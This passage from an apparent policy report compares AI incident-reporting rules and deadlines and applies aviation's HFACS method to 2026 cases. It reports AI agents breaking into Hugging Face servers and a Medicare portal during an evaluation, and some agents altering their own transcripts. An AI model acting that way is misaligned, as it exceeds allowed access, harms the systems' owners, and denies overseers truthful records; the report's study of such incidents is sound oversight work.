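According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), OpenAI plans to write its own standards for when and how a company should communicate AI incidents, and intends them for other developers too. A company that has had several incidents knows which facts are hard to establish early, but it also has an interest in which facts it must report.

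### Behaviour fields compared

"Free text" in the table means that a reporter could include the information but has no separate field for it.

| Instrument | Persistence | Autonomy | Severity | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 and draft form | Free text | No levels in the Act | Decides whether to report and by when | Free text |
| Code of Practice | Could appear in the chain of events | Could appear in the chain of events | Decides whether to report and by when | Could appear in the chain of events |
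| SB 53 and amended RAISE | Not defined | Only in a clause on "meaningful human oversight" | Thresholds in the definition | Not specified |
| OECD framework | Free text | Four levels, optional | Five levels, required | Free text |
| ETSI | Free text | Four levels, optional | Four distinct levels, required | Free text |
| Dixon and Frase | Not a main component | Not a main component | Included, with frequency of harm | Not a main component |
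| Ezell and colleagues | Logs, access records and state of tools | Logs and access to tools | No scale | Countable from full logs |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Free text | Optional free text | Types and amounts of harm | Free text |

These forms have the most developed fields for severity because authorities need it to decide what to do first. They have no field for the number of attempts, although it is one of the easier facts to extract from a complete log. Adding a line to any of these forms for the number of attempts after the first block and the number of comparable runs would fill much of this gap.

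### The clock in the Medicare portal case

Legal deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, which can be long after it happens. In OpenAI's Medicare portal case, the access took place in June 2026, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10. The case is only an illustration of how the laws above are worded, since they may not have applied to it.

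OpenAI learned of the incident 32 to 91 days after it happened, depending on the exact dates, and the Australian government learned of it 10 to 40 days after that. Notice on September 10 would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI became aware on August 26 or later, and a 10-day limit only if it became aware on August 31. It would have missed a limit of two, three or five days. Even a two-day limit would have shortened the second delay but not the first.

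"Becoming aware" could refer to several moments:

- a monitoring system raises an alert
- an employee reads the alert and sees that something is wrong
- staff establish that the company's own agent was responsible
- staff conclude that the harm meets the legal definition.

These moments can be days apart. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face intrusion by July 17 but didn't connect it with its own agents until about July 20.

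Article 73's reporting deadline runs from awareness of the serious incident, but the draft's definitions chapter doesn't explain what awareness means. The draft does tell providers to send an initial report if they can't yet say whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible. Awareness therefore can't require full knowledge of the consequences, and the deadline seems most likely to start at the second or third moment. The Code's wording on reasonable suspicion suggests an earlier start, between those two moments.

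Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when a critical safety incident is discovered. Access to a government portal doesn't qualify by itself, so the period would never start without an injury, catastrophic harm or a case of deception that met the law's conditions. New York's announcement uses the word "determining", which best fits the last of the four moments. A company has the most control over that moment because its lawyers can take as long as they need to reach a conclusion.

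If the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, companies that monitor their systems badly also get more time. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Lawmakers could require monitoring separately, or require every report to give both the start date and the detection date, so that a long gap is at least visible. A company may also lose evidence during a long gap. A developer that kept its logs for only 30 days would have deleted the logs of the June access before August.

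Who receives a report matters as much as when it is filed. Reports under these laws go to an office in the EU, California or New York, and none of those offices is responsible for an Australian portal. A developer could meet every deadline without telling the organisation whose system its agent had entered.

### A lesson from aviation

Aviation has a long tradition of reporting accidents and near misses in detail. Ezell and colleagues drew on one of its tools, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which classifies causes at four levels. Applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, it gives the following result:

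| HFACS level | Example from the intrusion |
|---|---|
| Organisational influences | OpenAI tested its models without the usual filters, on a shared package store that could reach the internet |
| Unsafe supervision | On June 27, responders advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Many tasks were impossible, and agents held a false belief about the scorer |
| Unsafe acts | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |

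A report should therefore cover the decisions of managers and supervisors as well as the final act. Public accounts of the intrusion include a great deal about the agents in the last row and very little about the second row. A form with a compulsory section for each level would have made that gap obvious.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. HFACS was designed for people, and its lowest level includes errors of skill, which make sense for a pilot with a known training record. An agent's mistake may come from its weights, its instructions or the software around it, and hundreds of copies can make the same mistake at once. Some of the July agents also altered their own transcripts, whereas a crew can't normally rewrite the flight recorder during a flight. However, investigators can rerun an agent under nearly the same conditions, which they can't do with a crew.

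Aviation authorities also know roughly how many flights take off each year, so they can turn a count of accidents into a rate. AI developers know how many runs they launch, but none of these laws or standards has a field for that number.
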